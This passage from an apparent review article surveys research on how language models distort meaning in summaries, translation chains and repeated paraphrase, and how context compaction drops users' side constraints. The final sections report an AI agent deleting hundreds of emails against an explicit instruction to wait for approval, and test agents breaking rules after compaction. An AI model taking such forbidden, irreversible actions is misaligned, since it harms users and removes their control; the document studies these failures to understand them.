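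Larger models did not reliably distort less. On news rewriting, distortion fell from 74.8 percent with Claude Haiku 4.5 to 55.7 percent with Claude Opus 4.7, but gpt-5.4 did slightly worse than gpt-5.4-nano. On radiology paraphrases, the two Claude models scored almost the same, at 29.1 and 27.4 percent.

The measured rates were lower in whole documents, at 15 to 25 percent of the matched claims in 500 academic abstracts and 2 to 5 percent of the matched sentences in 800 radiology reports. In the abstracts, models raised certainty 3 to 11 times as often as they lowered it. For this experiment, the judge also had to match claims in the output to claims in the source, and the team has not validated that step against human readers. The method may therefore partly explain the lower rates.

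When the team told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing unsupported and leave the certainty unchanged, average distortion fell from 50.6 to 40.1 percent for scientific paraphrases and from 64.3 to 41.9 percent for news. The instruction about certainty brought increases and decreases roughly into balance. The average δ would then have been close to zero and looked like success, although about four in ten rewrites still differed from their source. A tester therefore has to report the share of changed messages as well as the average change.

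It is still unclear why certainty rises. Belem and colleagues tested whether models strengthen the claims they treat as true, and found no meaningful correlation. They also suggest two other explanations, that models imitate the conventions of each genre or that training on human preferences rewards decisive answers, but they tested neither.

### Hedges and other markers in translation chains

Translation can change how certain a text sounds, even when nobody asks for a new style. *The Broken Telephone Changes Tone*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, followed 600 BBC News articles through 12 rounds of translation into another language and back. The study tested 17 configurations, varying the intermediate language, the translating model and the arrangement of the chain. It counted small linguistic markers, whereas earlier work such as *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025)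 looked at factual changes in similar chains.

Hedges such as "may" and "possibly" became less common. Evidential markers, which indicate where a claim comes from ("reportedly", "according to"), became more common, as did factive markers, which present a claim as established ("showed that", "realised that"). The researchers conclude that tentative claims may read as more certain as a result. The texts also became more formal. Active verbs became rarer, nouns replaced verbs ("the approval of the restart" for "Ortiz approved the restart"), and passive sentences tended to lose the phrase that names who acted. Losing that phrase omits a fact that some receivers need, such as who approved the restart.

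The rise in evidential markers seems to conflict with Ghafouri and Ferrara, who found that retelling removes attributions, hedges and quotations. But the tasks differ, since a translator has less reason to shorten a text than a model that retells it. A text can also gain words like "reportedly" and still lose the name of the source.

More generally, word lists don't capture what a word does in its context, a limit noted in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era* (2026), which counted hedges in scientific abstracts before and after the release of ChatGPT. In "The valve may open at 3 bar", for example, "may" could express doubt, permission or a normal range of behaviour. Word counts take little computation and need no judge, so they suit large collections of text. But a tester still has to compare the two versions of a claim to find out whether it has become firmer.

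### Summaries that widen the scope of research

A summary can keep its hedges and still claim too much, by covering more people or situations than the source did. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the texts they summarised, which were 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles from leading journals. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

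- Generics, which describe a whole category without a number or a "some", as in "parental warmth is protective".
- Present-tense results, which turn what happened in one sample into something that happens in general.
- Recommendations, which turn a finding into advice about what to do.

"Pump B fails in the cold" states the result generically and in the present tense, while the source gave a number and used the past tense. "Replace the seal" would have been a recommendation.

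Two specialists coded the texts, and a third recoded 100 of them without knowing their sources. Agreement was good, with kappas between 0.79 and 0.95. Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many summaries contained one, first when the prompt only asked for a summary and then when it also told the model not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple request | Request for accuracy |
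|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 19 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 56 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 51 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

The models rarely removed a broad conclusion that was in the original. With the simple request, LLaMA 3.3 did so in only 2 cases, but it added a broad conclusion to 71 summaries whose originals had none.

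Some of the changes are small. One original reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in" significantly more of a certain kind of extra heartbeat, and the summary switched to the present tense, "does not significantly increase". Other changes could affect treatment. An abstract on the diabetes drug dulaglutide concluded that two particular weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but LLaMA 3.3 called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for young people with the disease. The quoted conclusion doesn't mention safety, so an entailment check from source to message would flag "safe" as well as the wider scope.

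Peters and Chin-Yee conclude that newer models tend to overgeneralise more. In their table, that trend depends heavily on ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3. Without those two, the four remaining newer models average 39.5 broad summaries with the simple request, compared with 38.5 for the four older models. The researchers also reached most of the newer models through chat websites and the older ones through a programming interface, so the conditions differed. The evidence is much stronger for large differences between models than for a trend over time.

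For full articles, they compared three systems' summaries with those that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The human summaries did not differ significantly from the articles in how often they contained broad conclusions, while the models' summaries were "nearly five times" as likely as the human ones to contain them. That figure is an odds ratio of 4.85, not a ratio of probabilities. If 40 percent of the human summaries contained a broad conclusion, about 76 percent of the models' summaries would, which is less than twice as many. The human summaries were also written by specialists for other specialists, and summaries from a university press office might have contained more broad conclusions.

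Peters and Chin-Yee found that asking for accuracy roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, although it helped with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By contrast, Belem and colleagues found that an instruction against unsupported content was associated with less distortion. The two studies also disagree about temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. Peters and Chin-Yee found 76 percent lower odds of a broad conclusion at temperature 0 than at 0.7, while Belem and colleagues found more certainty distortion without random sampling than with it. The tasks, the measures and most of the models differ, so neither a cautious prompt nor a low temperature is a dependable remedy. Developers have to test both on the relay they use.

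There appears to be no direct replication of the 2025 experiment with newer models. *Generics in science communication* (2026), a related survey, found that language models rated generic scientific conclusions higher than laypeople and experts did, and that ChatGPT-5 preferred generics for reporting science while the human respondents disliked them. Models may therefore write generics because they rate them as more credible than people do. If so, a model that grades messages may overlook the same fault. Including some generics among the false conclusions in an implication test would test whether it does.

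The source itself may overstate its findings. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, to rate the strength of the main claim in different parts of research articles. Outside the social sciences and humanities, claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion. A sub-agent that reads only abstracts could therefore pass every entailment check and still report findings to its lead agent with too much certainty.

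### What journalists found in answers about the news

News answers are harder to interpret because the assistant chooses its own sources. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC organised one of the largest international studies of such answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters from 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions in 14 languages. Their journalists rated 2,709 answers.

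| Significant problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Any kind | 45% |
| Sourcing, such as a claim that the cited page doesn't support | 31% |
| Accuracy, including quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

The 45 percent figure includes failures other than distortion, so it can't be read as a rate of distortion in summaries. An assistant could fail by citing nothing, by finding an article from 2006, or by naming Pope Francis as the current pope a month after his death. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent or less for each of the other three assistants. Rates of accuracy problems were much closer, at 18 to 22 percent across all four. The journalists also had a stake in what they were judging, because companies had used the work of the journalists' employers.

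Individual examples are more useful for designing a test, because several contain claims that don't follow from the source, which a search for names and topics would miss. Perplexity told Czech Radio that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when it neither prohibits nor permits it. Gemini told the BBC that buying disposable vapes would become illegal, when the change applied to selling and supplying them. ChatGPT wrote that police had reopened a murder investigation after a man's exoneration, but according to the cited article, the new investigation began during his appeal. The last error wrongly implies that the police waited for the court's decision before investigating again.

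The BBC compared its part of the study with an earlier round from December 2024. The share of answers with any significant problem fell from 51 to 37 percent, and the share with a significant accuracy problem fell from 31 to 25 percent. The two rounds had only 362 and 237 answers and used different versions of the products, so the direction of the change is more reliable than its size. Assistants also refused less often. Across all 3,113 questions, including those that broadcasters added, they declined to answer only 17. The evaluators complained that assistants filled gaps with explanation where a journalist would have admitted that nobody knew.

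Quotations need a separate check. Of the 1,053 answers that contained direct quotes, 12 percent had significant problems with them. Perplexity quoted the head of the trade union Unite as objecting to "drastic pay reductions" without "any compensation", but the BBC article had "savage pay cuts" with "no mitigation". An entailment model might well classify the new version as supported, since its meaning is close to the original. But text inside quotation marks should be the speaker's exact words, so a program should search the source for the same string.

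## Repeated paraphrase and translation along a chain

When several models rewrite a text in turn, their changes may cancel out, or they may add up if most go in the same direction. Researchers study this with transmission chains, in which each participant works only from the previous participant's version. The researchers keep every version and can compare any of them with the original.

*When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (Perez, Kovač and colleagues, 2024) traces the chain design to *Remembering*, a 1932 book by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett. Each of his participants read a story and later wrote it down from memory, and the next participant read that version. A language model in a chain has the whole text in its context window while it writes. Its errors come from rewriting instead of forgetting, so findings about people may not apply to it.

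### What iterated-learning theory predicts

In iterated learning, each participant in a chain learns from what the previous one produced. Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed chains of participants who reason by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Under certain assumptions, such a chain drifts towards the participants' prior, which is what they expect before reading anything.

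Suppose that each reader has to judge whether the previous writer regarded the cause of a fault as open or settled. All readers expect 20 percent of causes to be open. A writer who regards the cause as open uses hedged wording 90 percent of the time and firm wording otherwise, and a writer who regards it as settled does the reverse. For a reader who sees hedged wording, the probability that the cause is open is

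p(open | hedged) = (0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

A reader who sees firm wording has a probability of about 0.03 of regarding the cause as open. Each reader picks an interpretation at random with these probabilities, then writes the next message to match. The table shows how likely the latest reader is to regard the cause as open.

| Number of readers | If the original writer regarded it as open | If the original writer regarded it as settled |
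|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 9% |
| 2 | 43% | 14% |
| 3 | 32% | 17% |
| 5 | 23% | 19% |
| 10 | 20% | 20% |

After ten readers, the original writer's view makes almost no difference. The chain is back to the 20 percent everyone expected at the start, even though every reader reasoned correctly.

Let h be an interpretation and d a message. If interpretations follow the prior p(h), message d occurs with probability p(d) = Σ p(d | h) p(h), summed over all interpretations. The next reader then reaches interpretation h′ with probability Σ p(h′ | d) p(d), summed over all messages, which equals p(h′). The distribution of interpretations therefore remains equal to the prior at every step.

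The result depends on four assumptions:

- Each reader sees only the previous reader's message.
- All readers have the same prior and know how writers choose their words.
- Each reader picks an interpretation at random according to its probability.
- Any interpretation can eventually lead to any other.

The result depends heavily on the third assumption. If readers always chose the more probable interpretation, the chain in the example would settle at 50 percent instead of 20. If these readers also expected only 5 percent of causes to be open, they would choose "settled" whatever the wording. The fourth assumption fails if the wording always matches the writer's view, because readers then make no errors and the original meaning survives indefinitely.

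Perez and colleagues are reluctant to assume that language models have priors the way people do. The theory is still a useful warning that a chain's output can come to reflect its participants' expectations. The rise in certainty that Belem and colleagues measured would be consistent with a prior that favors firm claims, but it doesn't show that the models have one.

### Translation chains of 100 round trips

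In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues had models translate English texts into another language and back, 100 times in a row. They used 150 texts of 100 to 200 words from each of three collections: book summaries, film scripts and BBC news articles from 2024. Two small open-weight models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, translated the texts through six languages in separate chains.

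The team compared each English version with the original using FActScore and five measures of textual similarity. FActScore is a claim-based checker that calculates the share of a version's facts that the original supports, and the team used Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge. Like any method that only checks a version's facts against the original, it misses facts that the version leaves out.

In one news item, a lorry driver was fined after slabs fell off his vehicle and wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. Llama repeatedly translated it into Thai and back. After 10 round trips, the bus in the text was fined $50,000 because a rock fell from it. After 100, a small car received $50,000 in compensation for a collision with a rock, and there was an explosion. The number 50,000 remained through all 100 round trips, but its meaning changed from the value of a car to a fine and then to compensation.

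The table gives the average gradient of FActScore for the news articles. A value further below zero means a faster loss.

| Intermediate language | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| French | −0.004 | −0.007 |
| German | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Dutch | −0.005 | −0.011 |
| Vietnamese | −0.008 | −0.027 |
| Chinese | −0.011 | −0.024 |
| Thai | −0.018 | −0.038 |

These values are useful for ranking the languages, but they can't be average losses per round trip over the whole chain, because FActScore runs from 0 to 1 and can't fall by 0.038 a hundred times.

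The paper contrasts French, German and Dutch, which use the Latin script, with languages that use other scripts. But script alone can't explain the ranking, because Mistral lost facts slightly faster with Vietnamese, which also uses the Latin script, than with Chinese. The team also suggests that models distort more in languages that were rare in their training data. This could explain the Vietnamese result, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

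Chains that mixed the two models did not benefit much from the stronger one. When the team picked a model at random for each translation through Thai, the gradient was −0.035, close to that of Mistral alone and about twice that of Llama alone.

The team also combined several languages in each iteration. With French and Thai, FActScore fell to 0.063 after 10 iterations. With Chinese and German added, it fell to 0.054. Both chains reached 0.04 after 100 iterations, so nearly all the loss came in the first 10. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* concludes that more languages increase distortion. However, each iteration took three translations in the first chain and five in the second, for totals of 30 and 50 after 10 iterations. The extra translations alone could explain the small gap in scores.

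Rephrasing without translation also caused drift. When the models rephrased 30 news articles in English 100 times, the texts moved steadily away from the originals. Llama's texts drifted most slowly, and those from a chain that mixed three models drifted fastest.

### Lower temperature and stricter prompts

The main chains used each model's default settings. In a smaller experiment with Llama, French and 30 news articles, the team varied the temperature from almost 0 to 1. At the lowest temperature, FActScore dropped slightly in the first two round trips and then stayed level. At a temperature of 1, it fell fastest and showed no sign of levelling off.

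One article was about UEFA, the governing body of European football. After 100 round trips at the lowest temperature, the article still reported that UEFA had fined the English and Irish football associations over booing during the national anthems. At a temperature of 0.75, it reported instead that the anthems themselves had caused offence. At 1, it attributed UEFA's sanctions to unspecified incidents before the match.

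The team also compared three prompts on 30 articles. The simplest only asked Llama to translate. The standard prompt, used in the main experiments, also asked it to preserve all the meaning. The strictest listed rules, including one against adding, omitting or modifying any detail. The stricter the prompt, the better the chain preserved both wording and facts. The paper plots the effects of temperature and prompts as curves but doesn't give a number for how much distortion either one prevented.

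The paper's abstract calls degradation inevitable, which is a stronger claim than these results support. The low-temperature chain lost a little at the start and nothing after that. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the strong model in Zeng's experiment lost almost nothing when it rewrote short briefs six times.

### Attractors

Retelling can also change the general character of a text. If repeated retelling moves texts from many different starting points towards the same state, that state is called an attractor. To look for attractors, Perez and colleagues ran 50-hop chains with six models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini, two versions of Llama 3, Mistral-7B and Mixtral-8x7B. These models were common in 2024 but are now old.

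The 20 starting texts were scientific abstracts, news articles and social media comments. The models had to rephrase the text without changing its meaning, take inspiration from it to write a new one, or continue it. For every combination of model, task and text, the researchers ran five chains and measured four properties:

- Toxicity, the probability that a text is rude or disrespectful, as estimated by a classifier.
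- Positivity, a score from −1 to 1 based on the emotional value of the words.
- Difficulty, an estimate of the years of schooling a reader needs, based on sentence length and the share of long words.
- Length, in characters.

They then fitted a straight line that predicts a property's final value from its initial one:

value after 50 hops = I + s × initial value

Here I is the intercept and s the slope. If s lies between −1 and 1, repeating the formula leads to a fixed value, the attractor's position:

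position = I / (1 − s)

The attractor's strength is 1 − |s|. At a strength of 1, the initial value has no influence on the final one.

Suppose the line for length has an intercept of 300 characters and a slope of 0.4. The attractor is then at 500 characters and has a strength of 0.6. A text of 1,500 characters would shrink to 900 after 50 hops and 660 after 100, while a text of 100 characters would grow to 340 and then 436.

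Every combination of model, task and property had an attractor by this definition, but even a slope of 0.95 would count, so the attractors' strengths are more informative. Toxicity had the strongest attractors and in most chains fell quickly to nearly zero. Positivity changed little when models rephrased texts but shifted noticeably in the freer tasks. GPT-3.5 and the smaller Llama shortened texts on average, while GPT-4o-mini and Mixtral lengthened them. Difficulty could look stable after one hop and still change a lot later.

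Attractors were stronger when the instructions gave models more freedom. Compared with asking models to rephrase a text, asking them to take inspiration from it raised attractor strength by 0.04 to 0.24, and asking them to continue it raised attractor strength by 0.22 to 0.42 (95 percent credible intervals). These tasks differ in more than freedom, so the researchers also asked one model for changes ranging from "very minor" to "radical". More freedom again strengthened the attractors, except the one for text length.

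One starting text was an angry message to someone who had accused the writer of lying and mocked the writer's service in Vietnam. After 50 hops of rephrasing by GPT-3.5, it was a calm explanation of why the friendship had to end. It still mentioned the accusation and Vietnam, but the insults were gone. When the task was instead to write something inspired by the previous text, 50 hops produced a piece in praise of empathy and sincere relationships. When the task was to continue the text, 50 hops produced a tribute to a friend who had died.

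A message that becomes more polite along the chain loses fidelity if the receiver needs the original tone. For example, a complaint that reaches a support agent in mild language may seem less urgent than it was.

A model's behaviour on the first hop can also be a poor guide to its behaviour later in the chain. When the models took inspiration from texts, Mistral-7B's first versions were less toxic than those of the smaller Llama, but after nine hops Llama's were much less toxic. Laban and colleagues similarly found that two models with almost equal scores after one round trip of document editing had very different final scores.

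The four properties describe tone and form. A text could keep all of them and lose every fact, so the experiment doesn't measure how much factual content the chains preserved.

### Chains that settle and chains that keep changing

In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) examined whether a chain ever stops changing. They treated each chain as a Markov process, in which the next sentence depends only on the current one and the fixed instructions. They took 150 opening sentences from each of the three collections in the translation study. GPT-4o-mini and three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters rephrased each sentence 50 times.

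With greedy decoding, where the model always chooses the most probable next token, the chains usually reached a fixed sentence or a short cycle within a few steps. Qwen2.5-7B alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". If a model's output depends only on its input, a chain has to cycle as soon as any sentence repeats.

With random sampling, many chains kept producing new sentences. Qwen still alternated between the same two sentences, but Llama-3.1-8B expanded the five-word sentence to 36 words over 50 steps. In the expanded version, the prologue offered background information, established the setting and laid a foundation for later events. None of this was in the source, although the model was instructed to preserve all of the original meaning.

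To check whether these chains would settle later, the researchers ran GPT-4o-mini for 500 steps with sampling.

| Measure | Film scripts | Book summaries | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of distinct sentences after 50 steps | 24.1 | 24.2 | 30.7 |
| Average number of distinct sentences after 500 steps | 104.2 | 105.6 | 162.8 |
| Chains with at most 3 distinct sentences in the last 50 steps | 7.3% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
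| Chains with a completely new sentence in the last 50 steps | 67.3% | 66.0% | 76.0% |

Most chains were therefore still changing, while a small minority had nearly settled. Alternating between prompts, or between GPT-4o-mini and the newer DeepSeek V4 Flash, did not eliminate repetition. Whole paragraphs rarely recurred word for word, but individual sentences often did. The sentence "I don't think so" appeared in all 50 versions of one paragraph.

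The number of distinct sentences doesn't measure fidelity. Geng and colleagues counted two sentences as different if a single character differed, so a chain could produce a hundred harmless variants. A chain could also settle on a sentence that is wrong, so even if the last few versions of a message are identical, a tester still has to compare them with the source.

The experiments also show where the iterated-learning prediction can fail. Geng and colleagues prove that when two chains use the same model and instructions, each further step leaves the difference between their probability distributions the same or makes it smaller. Let X and Y be the distributions over sentences in the two chains, and let P describe one step. Then

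D(XP ‖ YP) ≤ D(X ‖ Y)

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The inequality is closely related to the data processing inequality, and it allows the difference to stop shrinking before it reaches zero. If one source leads into one closed cycle and another source into a different cycle, the last version still shows which source the chain started from. A chain forgets its source completely only if all starting points lead to the same set of sentences and the chain doesn't move through that set in a fixed rotation. Neither condition is certain for language models.

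### Removing the instruction to be accurate

These experiments partly measure the effect of their prompts. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025), an audit of 576 simulations of social behaviour with language models, argues that a prompt shouldn't prescribe the behaviour that a study then reports as a finding. One of its examples is a telephone game in which 15 agents were told to pass on information "as accurately as possible". This is apparently the experiment in *Exploring Prosocial Irrationality for LLM Agents* (2024), which found that agents relayed messages more accurately than people but tended to lengthen them, while people tended to shorten them.

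The audit reran the game with GPT-3.5 under three conditions. One group of chains kept the accuracy instruction, one had no instruction about accuracy, and one had an instruction to be as inaccurate as possible. Each group had 100 chains of 15 transmissions, with five chains for each of 20 source texts. The researchers measured each version's similarity to the original with SimCSE, a model that represents the meaning of a sentence as a vector.

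Without the accuracy instruction, similarity fell significantly faster (coefficient 0.011, P < 0.0001). Chains without an instruction did not differ significantly from those with the reversed one. The researchers present this as evidence that the high fidelity in the earlier study came from its prompt.

The first comparison supports that conclusion better than the second. The second comparison's P value of 0.079 doesn't show that giving no instruction has the same effect as an instruction to be inaccurate. Its coefficient was larger, at 0.044, but the estimate was about ten times less precise, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The rerun also used one old model and a general similarity score, which may not reflect a wrong name or number.

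The result weakens claims that models are naturally faithful messengers, or more faithful than people. It weakens studies of the relays themselves much less. *The PIMMUR Principles* explicitly excludes from its scope research on groups of machines that need not resemble human groups. An instruction to be accurate is a normal part of a working relay's design, so a test should include it if the real system does.

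The objection also doesn't explain the distortion in the other chains, which drifted despite instructions to preserve meaning. The main translation prompt in *LLM as a Broken Telephone* and Geng and colleagues' main rephrasing prompt both asked for all of the meaning, and Perez and colleagues told models that were rephrasing not to modify the meaning. Llama distorted the news articles more when the prompt was a plain request to translate. When Geng and colleagues shortened their prompt to a plain request to rephrase, the number of distinct sentences from GPT-4o-mini changed much less than it did between greedy decoding and sampling. An instruction can therefore greatly affect the facts in a text but have little effect on how much its wording varies.

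## Summaries that drop the user's instructions

In the chains described so far, each model received its instructions separately from the text passed down the chain. In compaction, the user's instructions are part of the history that the model summarises, so if the summary leaves one out, the agent continues without it.

### How compaction works

Compaction has three steps:

1. Trigger. The program that runs the agent counts the tokens in the history H. It starts compaction when ℓ(H) ≥ αL, where ℓ(H) is the length of the history, L is the size of the context window and α is a fixed fraction. With a window of 128,000 tokens and α = 0.8, this happens at 102,400 tokens.
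2. Summary. The program sends the history to a model, usually the one doing the task, and asks for a summary.
3. Replacement. The program starts a new context with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the summary and a request to continue.

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) report that coding agents usually wait to compact until the context window is 90 to 95 percent full. Tirmazi and colleagues add that some agents compact earlier because models reason less well over long inputs.

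Summarising prompts differ in whether they mention conditions set by the user. Anthropic's default prompt doesn't mention them. Its instructions are to write a summary for continuing the task and to include anything helpful, such as the current state and next steps. The Pi prompt, which the open-source agent OpenClaw uses, has a heading for constraints and preferences.

The summaries are short whatever the prompt. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026, a different team from that of *Facts Without Rules*), models compacted histories of 100,000 tokens into summaries of about 350 to 860 tokens. Summaries of 10,000-token histories were almost as long, so each part of a longer history gets much less space.

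### Why the conditions on a task are easy to lose

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Let Sarah know I'll be late, and from now on, show me every draft before you send it." The task is to notify Sarah. The request to see drafts is a side constraint, an instruction about how the agent may do a task, and it stays in force over later turns. The agent can still finish the same task without it.

A summary can omit a side constraint and still look complete. Salle and colleagues suggest that models write down what they need to continue a task, and they can continue without the constraint, though not correctly. Constraints are also harder to recover than the task itself. A coding agent can reopen its files and see what it was building, but the files normally don't record that the user told it to leave a certain module alone.

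Real sessions fit this explanation. Salle and colleagues took 44 coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between people and coding agents. They used a model to extract 269 constraints and check each against the next summary. The summaries lost 19 percent overall, but the rate depended strongly on the kind of instruction:

| Kind of instruction | Share lost |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6.2% |
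| How to work, such as pausing for review between phases | 35.9% |
| What not to do or change | 36.8% |

A judge from another model family put the overall loss at 24.5 percent, so the exact rates are uncertain.

Compaction normally leaves the system prompt intact because the program copies it into the new context. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) gave agents the same rules through different channels and compared how often the agents broke them before and after compaction. The violation rate didn't increase when the rules were in the system prompt, but it rose by 50 percentage points when they were in a user instruction, 45 when they were in a memory entry and 33 when they came from a tool.

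### The emails deleted from Summer Yue's inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, wrote on X that the AI agent OpenClaw had deleted emails from her inbox even though she had told it to "confirm before acting". The developer Simon Willison (2026) reproduced the post on his blog. Yue wrote that she couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to her computer. Her screenshots show her asking the agent what it was doing while it kept running deletion commands.

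According to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026), Yue asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", but it deleted more than 200 emails. The agent had worked well on a small test inbox for weeks.

Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails* reports that Yue blamed compaction. By her account, her main inbox was large enough to trigger it, and the agent then lost the instruction to wait. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* gives the same explanation. It would account for the weeks without trouble, but it is Yue's own diagnosis of one session.

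### Repeating the failure in a test inbox

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's summarising prompt. They gave the agent a mailbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to delete anything until told. The agent had a working delete tool, so only the instruction prevented it from deleting emails.

The emails came to about 157,000 tokens, and compaction occurred at 100,000, so the agent had to finish the job from a summary. Scripted replies such as "Keep going." prompted it to continue but never included approval for a deletion. The researchers saved 20 sessions at the point of compaction and continued each one five times, with a different reply each time, for a total of 100 sessions.

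| Stage | Sessions with an unapproved deletion |
|---|---|
| Before compaction | 0 of 100 |
| After compaction | 30 of 100 |
| After compaction, with the constraint restated in the next user message | 13 of 100 |

The summary kept the constraint in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8 percent) and in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary had lost the constraint (37 percent). In one session, the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

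These sessions are not fully independent, because each group of five shares one history and one summary. The zero before compaction therefore comes from 20 different histories. The contrast is still large, but another 20 summaries could give a rate well above or below 30 percent.

### Measuring retention and compliance

For a broader test, Wang and colleagues wrote 15 side constraints and placed each in 50 long histories of three kinds: tool use, web research and chat. They then shortened the histories with several compactors, some of which were models with a summarising prompt and others simpler programs.

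Retention is the share of compacted histories that still state the constraint. GPT-5.4 judged whether each history did, and its judgments matched a person's on all 50 examples in a blind check. Compliance is the share of cases in which a model working from the compacted history follows the constraint. The model receives a new request, such as emailing Sarah, and chooses between an action that follows the constraint and one that breaks it.

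With only two options, a model that has never seen the constraint will still often choose correctly. Effective retention corrects for this:

ER = (c_comp − c_full) / (c_ub − c_full)

Here c_comp is compliance after a history containing the constraint is compacted. The baseline c_full is compliance when the model sees a full history that never contained the constraint, and the upper bound c_ub is compliance when the constraint immediately follows the summary. An ER of 0 means the summary is no better than never stating the constraint, and an ER of 1 means it is as good as restating it.

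For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on tool-use histories, the three rates were 60.7, 46.1 and 98.4 percent:

ER = (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) = 14.6 / 52.3 ≈ 0.28

A compliance rate of 60.7 percent sounds like a partial success, but the summary delivered only 28 percent of the possible improvement.

A low ER isn't entirely due to the summary, however. When the model had the whole history, with the constraint at its start, it complied in only 65.1 percent of cases. Compaction lowered compliance by 4.4 points, so most of the gap to 98.4 percent existed without it. Compaction lowered compliance more when the model could write replies and call tools freely. On six constraints, with Anthropic's prompt, compliance was 73.4 percent with the full history, 31.8 percent with the summary, and 99.7 percent with the constraint restated after the summary.

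### Which constraints survive

Retention averaged 17 percent, but that average covers very different compactors. The table shows results for some of them when the constraint was in the first user message.

| Compactor | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 2.1% | 1.1% | 3.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
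| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Pi prompt | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

GPT-5.4-mini averages about 50 percent, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The other compactors average about 6 percent. The Pi prompt's heading for constraints helped with tool use and research but not with chat. Each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations on average, so a summariser could easily treat an instruction from the first one as out of date.

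Wang and colleagues also collected 126 constraints that people had written in GitHub issues (requests and bug reports for software projects). The six compactors tested on them, which did not include GPT-5.4-mini, retained at most 28.6 percent. Compliance was still 80 to 86 percent, perhaps because the agents' earlier work already reflected the constraints. The team couldn't calculate effective retention because it had no version of these histories without the constraints.

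Retention of the user's constraint fell as histories grew longer and rose when the constraint appeared later. On tool-use histories of 10,000 tokens, retention reached about 90 percent. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, it was 59 percent at 50,000 tokens and 36 percent at 100,000. In the longer histories, moving the constraint from the first user message to the middle raised retention to 57 percent, and moving it to the last user message raised it to 80 percent. The researchers attribute this to the distance between the constraint and the request for a summary, which comes at the end.

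Repeating a constraint helped it survive summarization, up to about ten repetitions, and the benefit levelled off by about 30. Changing the phrasing helped less. With the same model and prompt, a constraint with no added wording survived in 24.4 percent of tool-use cases. Adding "This is an important constraint:" raised this to 38.3 percent, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36.3 percent. Using both gave 37.1 percent, no better than the first alone.

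### Results on larger models

Apart from GPT-5.4-mini, all the compactors in these tests were open-weight models or simple programs. Chen tested seven more models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, on nine rules such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule when it was in view, but after compaction they broke it in 30 percent of cases. The rate was 19 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and ranged from 0 percent for GLM-5.1 to 59 percent for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5.

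An analysis of five of the models found no violations in the 90 cases where the compacted history kept the rule, and violations in 38 percent of the 315 cases where it didn't. Some of these cases included deliberate attempts to make the summariser omit the rule. GLM-5.1's good result depended on which model had written the summary. On the five organisation-specific rules, it committed violations in 7 percent of cases when using its own summaries and 53 percent when using DeepSeek's.

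Violations of those organisation-specific rules rose most, by 50 points, compared with 6 for general safety norms. A model may refuse to reveal a customer's social security number without being given a rule, but it can't know the company's spending limit unless the context contains it. Chen also set tight word limits for the summaries. Summaries kept 88 percent of the rules at 300 words and 23 percent at 15 words, so the overall violation rate depends heavily on the word limit.

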